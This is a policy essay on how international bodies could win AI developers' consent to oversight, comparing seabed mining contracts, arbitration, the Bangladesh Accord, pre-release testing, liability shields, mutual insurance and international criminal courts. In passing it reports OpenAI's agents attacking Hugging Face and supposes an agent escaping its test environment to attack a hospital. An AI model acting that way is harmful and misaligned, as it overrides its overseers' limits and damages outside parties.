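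NOAA found the combined application substantially complete in March 2026 and fully compliant on 28 April. In May it certified a separate TMC USA application to explore another 122,000 square kilometres. Certification only lets the agency begin an environmental review, so Investing News Network's headline about an approved licence overstated the decision. Two conservation groups sued over this certification on 30 September, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). They argue that NOAA withheld documents the public had a right to see.

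The public could comment on the combined application until 19 October. NOAA then moved its certification decision from the end of October to mid-December, according to PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026). Boursorama's *Metals Company prévoit une décision de certification pour la demande consolidée* specifies that this decision concerns certification, although Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) makes it sound like the final step.

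In early December 2026 the company was still waiting for certification and had no American permit to mine. After certification, NOAA would have to prepare an environmental impact statement and take more comments. TMC USA expected to finish the process by the first quarter of 2027. Van Dyke reports in *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months* that NOAA's undersecretary, Erik Noble, promised the industry a first mining permit within twelve months.

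### The Authority's inquiry and the first contractors' cases

On 21 July 2025 the Authority's Council asked the Legal and Technical Commission to examine whether contractors were breaking their obligations, including through "direct or indirect actions" outside the Convention. All 21 contractors received a circular in January 2026, and each replied that it was not at risk of breaking its contract. The Commission then chose two contractors for further questions.

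NORI received the Commission's questions in a letter of 16 March. The Commission asked whether NORI had directly or indirectly helped anyone to take seabed resources outside the Convention, acted inconsistently with its exclusive rights, or shared exploration data with outsiders. NORI asked for the legal basis of the questions and the procedure for judging its answers. The Commission's chair replied that she could not take a position until the Commission met.

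On 5 June, NORI and TOML sued the Authority. They were the first contractors to bring a case before the Chamber since the Convention took effect in 1994. NORI complained that the procedure was unfair, but did not ask the judges to decide whether it had broken its contract. It asked them to suspend the inquiry until they had ruled on its complaint. The Authority answered that it had only asked questions, which was within its discretion, and that nobody had yet reached a conclusion.

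On 18 July the judges unanimously ordered temporary measures requiring the Authority to follow due process, explain its procedure and questions, and give NORI a reasonable time to reply. Both sides had to cooperate and avoid making the dispute worse. The judges reasoned that fair procedure is a legal requirement, so it falls outside Article 189's protection of the Authority's discretion. They did not suspend the inquiry, and they left the merits for a later judgment.

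Commentators disagreed about who had won. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case* (2026) emphasises that contractors can now challenge an investigation early. Oceanographic's *Deep sea mining* describes the order as a defeat for a contractor that had tried to block the inquiry. The law firm's account is more complete, because the judges ordered the Authority to do something it had resisted. The order's practical effect was modest, since the Authority could continue investigating once it had answered NORI's questions.

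Two days after the order, the Council extended NORI's exploration contract, which was about to expire. The extension lasts five years, according to PINA, a Pacific news service. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reports that the Council found NORI met all the criteria for renewal. Oceanographic reports that governments called the extension "not a sign of approval" and said the inquiry's outcome was still open. The Council usually meets in March and July, so it is unlikely to punish either contractor before spring 2027.

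### What the contract has and has not secured

NORI worked to keep its contract even while its sister company was applying for a US permit, so the contract evidently still has value. One likely reason is that the Authority could otherwise give the area to someone else. Another is that Article 137 forbids member states to recognise rights to minerals taken outside the Convention. TMC USA may need help from these states because it is still looking for processing plants and has considered existing ones overseas. Allseas, which provides its mining ship, has its headquarters in Switzerland, a member state.

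The threat of losing the contract did not stop The Metals Company from applying to the United States for a mining permit. Its subsidiary NORI holds the contract, and neither the parent company nor TMC USA ever signed anything with the Authority. To punish NORI for their conduct, the Authority would have to show that NORI itself had broken its contract, for instance by giving them its data. To end the contract, it would have to show a serious, persistent and wilful violation. If the United States grants the permit, the Authority cannot ask an American court to stop the mining, because Article 39 applies only in member states.

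The members have voiced support for the Authority but taken little action. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) reports that at their July meetings they unanimously highlighted the Convention's importance and reaffirmed the Authority's exclusive mandate. They also discussed asking the Chamber for an advisory opinion on mining outside the Convention. Such an opinion would not bind the United States, but it could clarify members' obligations when their own shipping companies, refiners or investors take part.

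### What an AI body could offer in exchange for consent

An AI developer has no comparable reason to sign a contract with an international body. It can already buy chips, build data centres and sell its models under national law. To create such a reason, states would have to give the body control over something developers need and let it attach conditions to access.

Advanced chips are an obvious candidate for a resource that an international body could control, since few companies make them. In a contractual version of Belfield's plan, a developer would sign with the body before buying chips and would accept its inspections and halt orders. But a developer that already has its chips can break the contract and finish its current training run before the loss of future deliveries hurts it. Leasing the chips, on the Euratom model, would give the body more control, but the body would need a way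 to switch them off, because they would still be in the developer's building.

Computing capacity would be easier to withdraw. The body could run its own data centre and rent out time on it, or member states could require cloud companies to serve only developers that had signed. If a developer disobeyed, the operator could cut off its access within minutes. This would work well for universities and smaller companies, but the largest developers, which the body would most need to reach, have their own data centres.

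One advantage of offering market access is that developers need it for as long as they want to sell. On its own, the power to close a market gives the body little control over research that never leads to a product, as the dispute over the EU's AI Act shows. But a developer could agree by contract to inspections of all its training runs, including those in countries outside the treaty, in return for access to the members' markets. The body would not need to show that the research was connected to those markets. The host state could still keep the inspectors out, but the developer would then lose its access.

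Whichever of these the body controlled, the parent company and all its subsidiaries should have to sign the contract. The contract should also make it a breach to seek the same chips, computing or sales outside the system. Otherwise, a developer could keep one subsidiary inside the system while another looks for a government that requires less, as The Metals Company has done.

Some differences from seabed mining are harder to fix. No state owned the deep seabed, so governments could hand it to the Authority without giving up territory or an existing industry. Data centres are on national territory, and the companies that run them are among the most valuable in the world. A mining contract keeps rivals off the site, which helps the contractor raise money. An AI contract would impose obligations without that protection, unless developers that refused to sign could not get chips or customers.

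Delay also has opposite effects in the two fields. The Authority has worked on its mining rules for twelve years without finishing them, and nobody has mined the Area commercially in that time because its members' companies need permission first. AI developers can train new models unless somebody stops them. If an AI body took as long to write its rules, its members would have to ban large training runs in the meantime or accept that the most important ones would happen without its oversight.

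The United States could also do more damage to an AI body than it has done to the Authority. It can offer a seabed mining company an alternative permit, but the company still needs ships, processing plants and customers, some of which it may have to find in member states. An American AI developer that refused a contract with the AI body would still have most of what it needed at home.

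## Arbitration and testing that companies agree to

A seabed contractor accepts an international court's jurisdiction because it wants a mining contract. Companies have also accepted arbitrators, factory inspectors and AI model testers when no international authority controlled anything they needed. Some wanted money from a government, while others feared a boycott or hoped to avoid regulation. How firmly they were bound depended largely on why they agreed.

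In arbitration, the parties agree to let private judges decide their dispute and to accept the result. Under the New York Convention of 1958, courts in more than 170 states, including the United States and China, enforce awards made in other countries and can refuse only on a few grounds. This gives arbitration an advantage over the International Court of Justice, whose judgment the US Supreme Court declined to enforce in Medellín v. Texas. American courts routinely enforce foreign arbitral awards against American companies that agreed to arbitrate.

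The advantage is greatest when the award is for money. The United States and China apply the New York Convention only to commercial disputes, so a contract between a developer and an oversight body would have to describe their relationship as commercial. Courts also differ on whether to enforce an arbitrator's temporary orders, which would probably include an urgent order to halt a training run.

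### Investors who consent by filing a claim

In a typical investment treaty, two states promise to treat each other's investors fairly and agree in advance to arbitrate with any investor who complains. The investor consents later, by filing a claim. A government can rarely start a case itself, because the investor has not yet agreed to arbitrate and the treaty usually gives investors rights without duties. The government's best opportunity is to file a counterclaim after the investor has sued.

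Article 46 of the convention of the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes, a World Bank body, allows counterclaims that arise directly from the subject of the dispute and fall within the parties' consent, according to the text quoted in DIPublico's *Urbaser v Argentina*. In that case, Urbaser and another Spanish company brought a claim over their investment in a water and sewerage concession in part of Greater Buenos Aires. Argentina counterclaimed that the concession company had invested too little and had thereby violated residents' human right to water. The companies filed their claim in July 2007, and the arbitrators gave their award in December 2016, according to IISD's *Urbaser v. Argentina* (2018).

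The Urbaser tribunal was the first to accept jurisdiction over a human rights counterclaim. The treaty between Spain and Argentina let either side start arbitration, so the investors could not limit their consent to their own claims. The tribunal also rejected the view that only states can have duties under international law, noting that companies already invoke international rights under investment treaties. It held that companies must not engage in activity aimed at destroying human rights. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Holding investors to account for human rights violations through counterclaims* explains that Argentina still lost its counterclaim because the tribunal found that the duty to provide water belonged to the state.

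A prohibition on deliberately destroying rights would be of little use against a developer that had only been careless. Ecuador was more successful against Burlington Resources, an American oil company that had sued it over oil taxes and the seizure of its oil fields. Ecuador counterclaimed for pollution and badly maintained equipment, relying mainly on its own environmental law. In February 2017 the arbitrators ordered Burlington to pay Ecuador about $42 million and Ecuador to pay Burlington about $380 million.

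Burlington had specifically agreed in 2011 to let the tribunal hear the counterclaims, in return for a final decision on them in one place. An oversight body could not count on a developer agreeing to the same. If the body could only bring counterclaims, it would have to wait for a developer to sue, and a developer that wanted nothing from it would never do so. A contract with developers would need to let either side start a case, as seabed mining contracts do, and to state the developer's duties in detail.

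### The Bangladesh Accord

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, which housed garment factories supplying Western brands, collapsed and killed 1,129 people. Unions and campaigners had already tried to get brands to sign a binding safety agreement, but only PVH, an American company, and Tchibo, a German retailer, had signed. Gap refused because the commitments would have been binding, according to WSR Network's *WSR Success Story Bangladesh Accord* (2017). Within weeks of the collapse, 43 companies signed a modified version, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement* reports that the number of brands had risen to 220 by July 2015.

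The brands agreed to disclose their supplier factories and pay for inspections. They had to make suppliers repair any hazards the inspectors found, and they had to pay prices that let the suppliers afford the repairs. If unions accused a brand of breaking these promises, the dispute went to a steering committee and then, if either side wanted, to binding arbitration.

Researchers at Warwick Business School interviewed 29 managers, campaigners and union officials about how this happened. The unions negotiated, and when a company resisted, they had campaign groups target it with petitions and protests. H&M, the largest buyer of Bangladeshi clothes, signed first. By then, Swedish retail workers had met its managers and threatened action, an advertisement in a major newspaper had called on it to sign, and a consumer campaign was being prepared. Pressure could also backfire, as when Topshop threatened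 to leave the talks after campaigners launched a petition against it. Topshop signed only after they withdrew the petition.

Ahlquist and Mosley (2021), in *Firm participation in voluntary regulatory initiatives*, used American customs records to identify importers that had joined neither the Accord nor the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. Companies were more likely to join one of these schemes if they had well-known brands, were publicly traded or bought a lot from Bangladesh. American companies were less likely to join, especially the Accord. Gap, Walmart and others set up the Alliance, which had inspections but did not create the same legal obligations as the Accord. Ahlquist and Mosley could trace only a minority of American clothing imports from Bangladesh to members of either scheme.

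Developers would probably respond similarly. A company with a famous chatbot has a reputation to protect, but one that sells mainly to other businesses or to its own government has less to fear from consumers. If a weaker agreement existed, reluctant developers could join that instead. The brands also signed after a disaster had killed more than a thousand people, so their agreement is a poor precedent for a system meant to prevent disasters.

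### What happened when unions enforced it

Two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, brought cases against two brands in July and October 2016. They accused the brands of failing to make suppliers repair factories on time and failing to make the repairs affordable. The steering committee, which had three brand and three union representatives, could not agree whether either brand was at fault.

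The brands then argued that the committee had made no decision, so there was nothing to take to arbitration, and that the arbitration clause was deficient. But the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Procedural Order No. 2* (2017) records that they were willing to arbitrate "for the purposes of the current dispute only". In September 2017 the three arbitrators allowed the cases to proceed, ruling that the committee's written statement that it could not agree was enough. Otherwise the brand representatives could have blocked any case by voting together. The arbitrators kept the brands' names secret but allowed basic information about the cases to become public.

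Both brands settled before the hearing planned for March 2018, and the arbitrators closed the cases that July, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018). The first settlement remained confidential. IndustriALL announced that the second brand would pay $2 million towards repairs in more than 150 factories and $300,000 into a fund for supply chain workers. IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* (2018) puts the brands' total payments at more than $2.3 million, which reveals little about the first brand's payment because the second had agreed to pay $2.3 million itself.

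The Accord's record is good for an agreement between private parties. By May 2018 its inspectors had visited more than 2,000 factories, and the factories had fixed nearly 90% of the safety problems found in the first inspections. The arbitration clause gave the unions a way to make reluctant brands pay, though no arbitrator ever decided whether a brand had broken the agreement.

The first case took about 17 months to reach a settlement, which would be far too slow to stop a training run. Part of the delay came from a vague clause, which drafters could avoid. The Accord's 2018 successor names The Hague as the seat of arbitration and the Permanent Court of Arbitration, an intergovernmental organisation there, as the administrator. An AI contract would also need an arbitrator on call and a duty to pause the training run while the case was pending.

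The consent of the unions and brands did not guarantee inspectors access to the factories, because the host state could still intervene. In May 2018, Bangladesh's High Court ordered the Accord to stop work there by November, although both sides had agreed to continue. The Supreme Court suspended the order.

### Athletes who have no real choice

Professional athletes often have to accept the jurisdiction of the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), in Lausanne, before they can compete. In *Mutu and Pechstein v. Switzerland* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights considered whether they accept it freely.

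Claudia Pechstein, a German speed skater and Olympic champion, received a two-year ban in 2009 over suspicious blood tests. The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) upheld the ban and refused her request for a public hearing. The European Court of Human Rights found that she could either accept arbitration or give up earning her living from skating. It therefore treated the arbitration as compulsory, so CAS had to offer the guarantees of a fair trial. A majority of the judges considered CAS independent enough, although two dissented. But the human rights court held that refusing her a public hearing had violated her rights.

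Chelsea dismissed Adrian Mutu, a Romanian footballer, in 2004 after he tested positive for cocaine, and CAS confirmed that he owed the club more than €17 million. The judges thought he had chosen arbitration freely, because the football rules allowed players and clubs to use other forums. He had not given up his right to impartial arbitrators, but they found no violation of it.

A developer that had to sign an arbitration clause to buy advanced chips would be in much the same position as Pechstein. The judgment suggests that this kind of pressure is acceptable if the arbitrators are independent and the procedure is fair. In 2025, in a case brought by the Belgian football club RFC Seraing, the EU's Court of Justice added that courts in the EU must be able to check CAS awards against the basic principles of EU law.

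Public hearings would be awkward in AI cases because the evidence might reveal how to misuse a model. The arbitrators could close those parts of the hearing, as courts do for state secrets. The European Convention on Human Rights does not bind the United States or China, but European courts might refuse to enforce an oversight body's awards if it ignored the Convention's standards.

### The Hague Rules

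A group chaired by Bruno Simma, a former judge of the International Court of Justice, published the Hague Rules on Business and Human Rights Arbitration in December 2019. They adapt the standard United Nations rules for commercial arbitration to disputes in which workers or communities accuse a company of abuse. Hearings are normally public, arbitrators can protect witnesses who fear retaliation, and an emergency arbitrator can act before the full tribunal is appointed. The Rules classify the dispute as commercial to help parties enforce awards under the New York Convention.

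The Rules apply only if both sides agree to them, either in a contract or after a dispute has begun. No arbitration under them appears to have become public, although some cases may be confidential. People harmed by a company often have no contract with it, and by the time they complain, the company has little reason to agree to arbitration. The same would be true of outsiders harmed by an AI system. An AI treaty could borrow much of the procedure, but developers would still have to sign an arbitration clause before anything went wrong.

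### Testing before release, and the American block

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, tests frontier models before release under voluntary agreements with the developers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models, and that changing this would take legislation.

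Companies have nevertheless given the institute access to some very capable systems. In December 2026 it reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved its hardest cyberattack test, a simulated company network that had taken five months to build. GPT-6.2 Astra finished in just over five hours without human help, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The network had no human defenders and the models ran without their usual safeguards, so the result is weak evidence about attacks on a well-defended target. Still, it shows that voluntary access can produce information governments need.

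The institute's access became uncertain in September. On 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the institute until US agencies had tested them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* says a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

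The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official explained that "they're American companies", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. This was only a request, and the reports do not mention a legal order. It is also not clear whether Anthropic had kept Mythos 5.1 from the institute on its own initiative or to please Washington. An outside tester may find it hard to tell whether the company or its government has refused access, and has no legal remedy against either.

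Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days. On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers had never confirmed a general loss of access. Narayan was confident that testing would continue, but said that anyone who relied on another country's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that he credited a recent summit with King Charles III for helping to secure access.

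Seventeen days is a long time in AI development, even if it is short for a diplomatic dispute. Anthropic and OpenAI both launched new models on 22 September, around the time the request became public. Britain could pass a law making testing a condition of selling there, as the EU has done. Such a law would make it harder for a developer to refuse testing, but it would not help if the US government forbade the developer to share the model. An oversight body would need the host state to promise not to interfere, in addition to the developer's contract.

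### Promises that nobody can enforce

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page text describes four layers of control: a company should monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

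The accord is not legally enforceable, though President Trump called it "morally binding". Its text says only that the signatories "believe each company should implement" the controls. Business Standard's *US AI accord* overstates this when it describes the companies as having committed to work with an outside auditor. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out that the word "will" appears only in a promise to meet regularly about standards.

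That critic used to negotiate agreements with companies for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States. By law, the committee's agreements to reduce a security risk must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. Companies sign them because they want to complete a deal that the government could otherwise block.

The accord has still had some effect. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and cited the accord as one reason. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the evaluators may see source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, which is more than the EU's AI Office has publicly demanded so far. But OpenAI was also under pressure because its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and California sued the company that same week, so it is hard to know how much the accord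 contributed. OpenAI also chose the evaluators and agreed with each one on what it would examine.

A company can also change its promises. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the development of more dangerous models if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it replaced the policy with a version that dropped this pledge. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It reasoned that if a careful developer paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace of development.

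That argument has some merit, and it supports binding all the leading developers at once. But the change also shows that a company's promise to itself is weak. Anthropic could rewrite its policy without anyone else's agreement, whereas the Bangladesh Accord let unions take signatory brands to arbitration. A developer's pledge to pause would be stronger in a fixed-term contract with an outside body that could sue if the developer broke it.

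### Liability protection in exchange for oversight

Governments could also win developers' consent by offering them legal protection. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that governments authorise private bodies to certify developers that meet a higher standard of care. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that joined would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for damages) over harm that customers caused by misusing their models. Several private bodies would compete, and the government would supervise them to prevent them from attracting developers through leniency.

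Suppose a criminal uses a certified developer's model to break into a hospital's computers. The hospital could sue the criminal but not the developer. If instead an agent escaped from the developer's own test environment and attacked the hospital, the developer would still be liable, because no customer would have misused anything. The protection therefore leaves a developer with good reason to control its internal research. But it moves part of the cost of misuse to victims, who may never find the criminal or recover any money.

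The more developers fear being sued, the more they would give up for this protection. If courts rarely hold developers responsible for their customers' crimes, the protection is worth little. A government could make the offer more attractive by first making liability stricter, but developers would then reasonably see the choice as not fully voluntary.

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that certifiers chosen by developers have no money at stake when they get it wrong. It favors mandatory liability insurance instead. Car insurers in the United States fund an institute that rates cars for safety, and they want accurate ratings because they pay for the accidents. An international body also could not offer the liability protection in Ball's plan unless the host state agreed to provide it, because only national lawmakers and courts can remove liability under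 national law.

### Mutual insurance between developers

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer for frontier developers, who would own the company and share its losses. The insurer would enforce safety standards, have members review each other's incidents and pool money for safety research. The proposal would create business for AI insurers, and co-author Cristian Trout works for one, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, as he disclosed in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026).

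A related plan on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make developers share the damages that one of them could not pay. If a developer with $100 billion in assets caused $300 billion of damage, ordinary liability would bankrupt it, and its victims would recover at most a third of their losses. If four other developers had to split the remaining $200 billion equally, each would owe $50 billion. Developers would therefore have a strong reason to inspect each other's safety work beforehand, and perhaps to set up a mutual insurer to do it for them.

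American nuclear operators already share costs this way. Each must buy as much private insurance as is available and pay an extra premium if any operator has a major accident. According to the blogger aashishreddy, this gave operators a stake in each other's safety, and they formed an industry body partly because a careless competitor could cost them money. But the law requires operators to take part. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) likewise combines required private insurance with a shared industry pool, and adds federal support for losses too large for either.

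Insurers have much more power over AI developers when insurance is compulsory. An insurer can make inspections a condition of cover and cancel the policy of a developer that refuses them. A developer that loses its cover can keep training if insurance is voluntary, but if the law forbids training without insurance, the cancellation works much like a halt order.

Shipping has made this work across borders. Shipowners' mutual insurers cover over 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage, and many ports turn away ships without proof of cover for oil spills. An AI mutual could have American, European and Chinese members, and states could refuse to let uninsured developers rent computing power or sell models. But it would have far fewer members than the shipping insurers, and one failure in a method they all used could cause losses for several of them at once. Its inspectors would also need to examine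 models from rival companies in rival countries, and a government that had kept its developers' models from a British institute might well keep them from the mutual.

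## Criminal courts and Security Council sanctions

An insurer or a testing institute can examine a developer's models only while the developer and its government allow it. The International Criminal Court (ICC) and the UN Security Council can act without the developer's consent, and sometimes without its host state's. The ICC can try company executives, and the Security Council can order states to freeze a company's assets. Neither has yet used these powers against an AI developer.

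### How a case reaches the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC), in The Hague, tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. About 120 states are parties to its founding treaty, the Rome Statute of 1998, but the United States, China and Russia are not.

For most of these crimes, the ICC has jurisdiction if the crime took place on a member state's territory, whoever committed it, or if a member's national committed it anywhere. The Security Council can also refer a situation in a state that never joined, as it did with Darfur, Sudan, in 2005 and Libya in 2011.

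Suppose that an AI treaty copied these rules and made it a crime to train models above a certain size, and that Norway joined but the United States did not. If an American developer exceeded the limit in a Norwegian data centre, the court could charge everyone responsible. If the developer used a data centre in Texas, the court could charge a Norwegian executive who took part but not her American colleagues. To charge them, it would need a referral from the Security Council, where the United States has a veto.

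Even when the ICC has jurisdiction, it must usually leave a case to any state that is investigating or prosecuting it, or that has investigated and decided not to prosecute. The ICC can take the case only if that state is unwilling or unable to genuinely investigate or prosecute. Lawyers call this complementarity.

Company executives have no special protection from ICC prosecution. Scheffer (2016), in *Corporate Liability under the Rome Statute*, gives the example of Joshua Arap Sang, head of operations at a Kenyan radio station, whom the ICC prosecuted over violence after the 2007 election. Prosecutors said he had used coded messages in his broadcasts to direct attacks. The judges ended the case in April 2016 for lack of evidence, and one judge thought witness intimidation and political interference had probably damaged it.

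An AI executive is currently unlikely to be prosecuted by the ICC, because training a dangerous model is not a crime under the court's statute. The executive would have to be involved in an atrocity, for instance by knowingly helping an army select civilians as targets, and the atrocity would have to be part of a situation that the ICC was investigating.

### Why the ICC cannot try companies

At the 1998 conference in Rome, France tried to bring companies under the ICC's jurisdiction. According to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the 1st Meeting* (1998), the French delegate wanted the new court to go at least as far as the Nuremberg Charter, which had let judges declare organisations criminal after the Second World War. Under the French proposal, the court could act against an organisation only after a person had committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction. It could then declare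 the organisation behind the crime to be criminal and fine it or confiscate the proceeds, and member states would have to carry out the decision.

Tanzania wanted companies to be liable because of allegations that firms in Rwanda had stored and distributed weapons for the genocide. Jordan and South Korea also supported the French idea, but many delegations opposed it. China objected that the Nuremberg declarations had served to prosecute individual members of organisations, not to punish the organisations. Sweden asked who would represent a company in court if its director was also on trial, and what would happen if the company closed down to escape punishment. Slovenia doubted that the conference had time to draft the necessary provisions, since it had recently needed some forty to introduce company liability into its own law.

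Complementarity caused a further problem. Ukraine asked what would happen in states whose law did not allow criminal charges against organisations. The ICC might treat their courts as unable to act and take over every such case, even though those courts worked well. Iran feared that criminal liability for organisations would discourage states from joining.

France and its supporters narrowed the proposal. The 3 July version, in the United Nations' *Working Paper on Article 23, Paragraphs 5 and 6* (1998), covered only profit-seeking corporations and excluded state bodies and non-profit organisations. The court could convict a corporation only if it had also convicted a person who controlled the corporation and had committed the crime on its behalf, with its explicit consent and in the course of its activities.

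A similar rule for AI would have large gaps. It would have excluded OpenAI in its early years, when it was a non-profit. A company could also escape liability if an engineer started a banned training run without senior management's approval, or if the responsible executive died before the verdict.

The delegates still had no agreed text on 6 July, and the conference ended on 17 July with a statute that covers only natural persons. Scheffer, who led the American delegation, blames the lack of time, the small number of states that then held companies criminally liable, and the risk that governments would refuse to ratify. Biggs, in *International Criminal Law and Corporate Actors*, reports that the working group's chairman also said time had run out.

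Many more states can now hold companies criminally liable, so complementarity would be less of a problem today, but the political resistance probably remains. Scheffer expects states whose economies depend on multinational companies to oppose any change, and the rules for amending the Rome Statute favour them. Two thirds of the member states would have to approve an amendment and seven eighths would have to ratify it. With 120 members, sixteen could block it by not ratifying.

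### The Lebanon Tribunal's contempt cases

An international criminal court later tried two companies. The Security Council had set up the Special Tribunal for Lebanon to try those accused of killing the former prime minister Rafic Hariri in 2005. Two Lebanese media companies, the broadcaster Al Jadeed and the newspaper publisher Akhbar Beirut, published what they presented as the identities of the tribunal's confidential witnesses. The tribunal charged both companies, and a senior journalist at each, with contempt of court.

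The judges first had to decide whether they could try a company. One accepted charges against a company in January 2014, but another ruled in July that the tribunal had no jurisdiction over companies. The American Society of International Law reported that the appeal judges reversed that ruling in October, reasoning that the ordinary legal meaning of "person" includes companies. They also relied on the tribunal's inherent power to protect its own proceedings.

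The international lawyer Dov Jacobs had criticised the January ruling for letting the judge create law to suit his own preferences. He was also unconvinced that "person" should have a wider meaning for contempt than for the other crimes the tribunal could try. This is a serious objection, because a company should be able to know in advance that a court can punish it. The appeal judges in the Akhbar Beirut case gave a better answer. A Lebanese company could already be punished at home for interfering with Lebanese courts, so it could have foreseen that an internationalised court guided by Lebanese law could punish it too.

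In September 2015 a judge convicted Al Jadeed's deputy head of news, Karma Khayat, on one count but acquitted the company because the prosecutor had not proved that her conduct could be attributed to it, according to International Justice Monitor's *Corporation Acquitted of Contempt at the Lebanon Tribunal* (2015). The appeal judges acquitted Khayat too in March 2016, so they did not need to decide when a company is responsible for its employees.

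In July 2016 the judge convicted the company Akhbar Beirut and its editor-in-chief, Ibrahim al-Amin, over two articles that claimed to identify 32 witnesses. He fined al-Amin €20,000 and the company €6,000, payable by 30 September, according to an order by the Special Tribunal for Lebanon (2016). Al-Amin paid almost two years late. The company still had not paid its fine in October 2018, as Naharnet's *STL* reported, and the tribunal depended on the Lebanese authorities to collect it.

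The precedent is narrow because, as Kyriakakis (2016) points out in *Corporations before International Criminal Courts*, the tribunal's jurisdiction over companies covered only offences against its own work, not the crimes it was set up to try. An AI court might use the same reasoning to punish a developer that destroyed evidence or exposed a confidential informant, but it could punish a banned training run only if the treaty gave it that power.

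### The Malabo Protocol

The African Union's Malabo Protocol of June 2014 would add a criminal section to a planned African Court of Justice and Human and Peoples' Rights. Article 46C would give that section jurisdiction over companies and all other legal persons except states.

Article 46C also covers how to prove what a company intended or knew. The prosecutor can prove intention by showing that the crime was company policy, and can infer the policy if it is the most reasonable explanation of what the company did. A company can also know something that no single employee knows in full. If one team at a developer knew how much computing power a training run would use, and another knew that the legal limit was lower, the court could find that the developer knew it was breaking the law. The French proposal, by contrast, required the conviction of someone in control of the company.

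No court has been able to apply these rules, because the Protocol needs fifteen ratifications to take effect. Twelve years after its adoption, only Angola had ratified it (Ayuko, 2026, *The “Impunity Clause” by Another Name*).

Company liability alone does not explain governments' hesitation over the Protocol, which would also create a court for crimes that governments commit. They have hesitated even though it protects serving heads of state and senior officials from prosecution. Ayuko suggests that no immunity may be generous enough to make political elites comfortable with such a court. An AI treaty could avoid some of this resistance by leaving atrocity crimes to other courts and covering only breaches of its own rules.

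### What an AI treaty could borrow from the ICC

Pearce argues in *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* that drafters of a treaty to limit advanced AI should study the ICC. Private companies and researchers would do most of the work that such a treaty restricted, so Pearce looks beyond the nuclear and chemical inspectorates to the ICC, which he regards as the leading international institution that enforces obligations on persons other than states.

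Pearce worries in particular about a company that does banned research in one country and profits from it in another. A Japanese regulator, for example, could inspect a developer's work in Japan but could not reasonably investigate everything the company did elsewhere, while an international body could. Pearce would borrow complementarity and states' duties to cooperate from the ICC, and would treat the court's handling of non-state persons as a model.

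Pearce concedes that the ICC prosecutes people, while an AI treaty would mainly have to deal with companies. He also grants that the ICC's crimes may seem far worse than exceeding a limit on computing power, and that the court is often criticized. He thinks it unlikely that governments would put AI development under an international criminal court, and he assumes that they have already agreed to a treaty. He claims only that an AI treaty needs some penalty for violations and that its drafters can learn from the ICC. That is hard to dispute, but some of the parts he wants to borrow would work better than others.

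Complementarity would make a treaty easier to accept, because a host state could keep control of a case by prosecuting its own developer. It would also give states a reason to pass the necessary laws. But deciding whether a national investigation is genuine takes time, and a government that wanted to protect its developer could prolong its investigation until the training run was over. Complementarity would therefore suit penalties after a violation better than orders to halt a run. For halt orders, the treaty could give the host state a day or two to act before the oversight body did.

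Part 9 of the Rome Statute requires member states to arrest suspects, search premises, hand over documents and freeze assets when the ICC asks. A state can withhold evidence on national security grounds, but it must first discuss other options with the court, such as closed hearings. This rule is much stricter than the American chemical weapons statute, which lets the president refuse an inspection outright. An AI treaty would need similar cooperation rules for cloud companies and chip suppliers, since the evidence might be spread across several countries.

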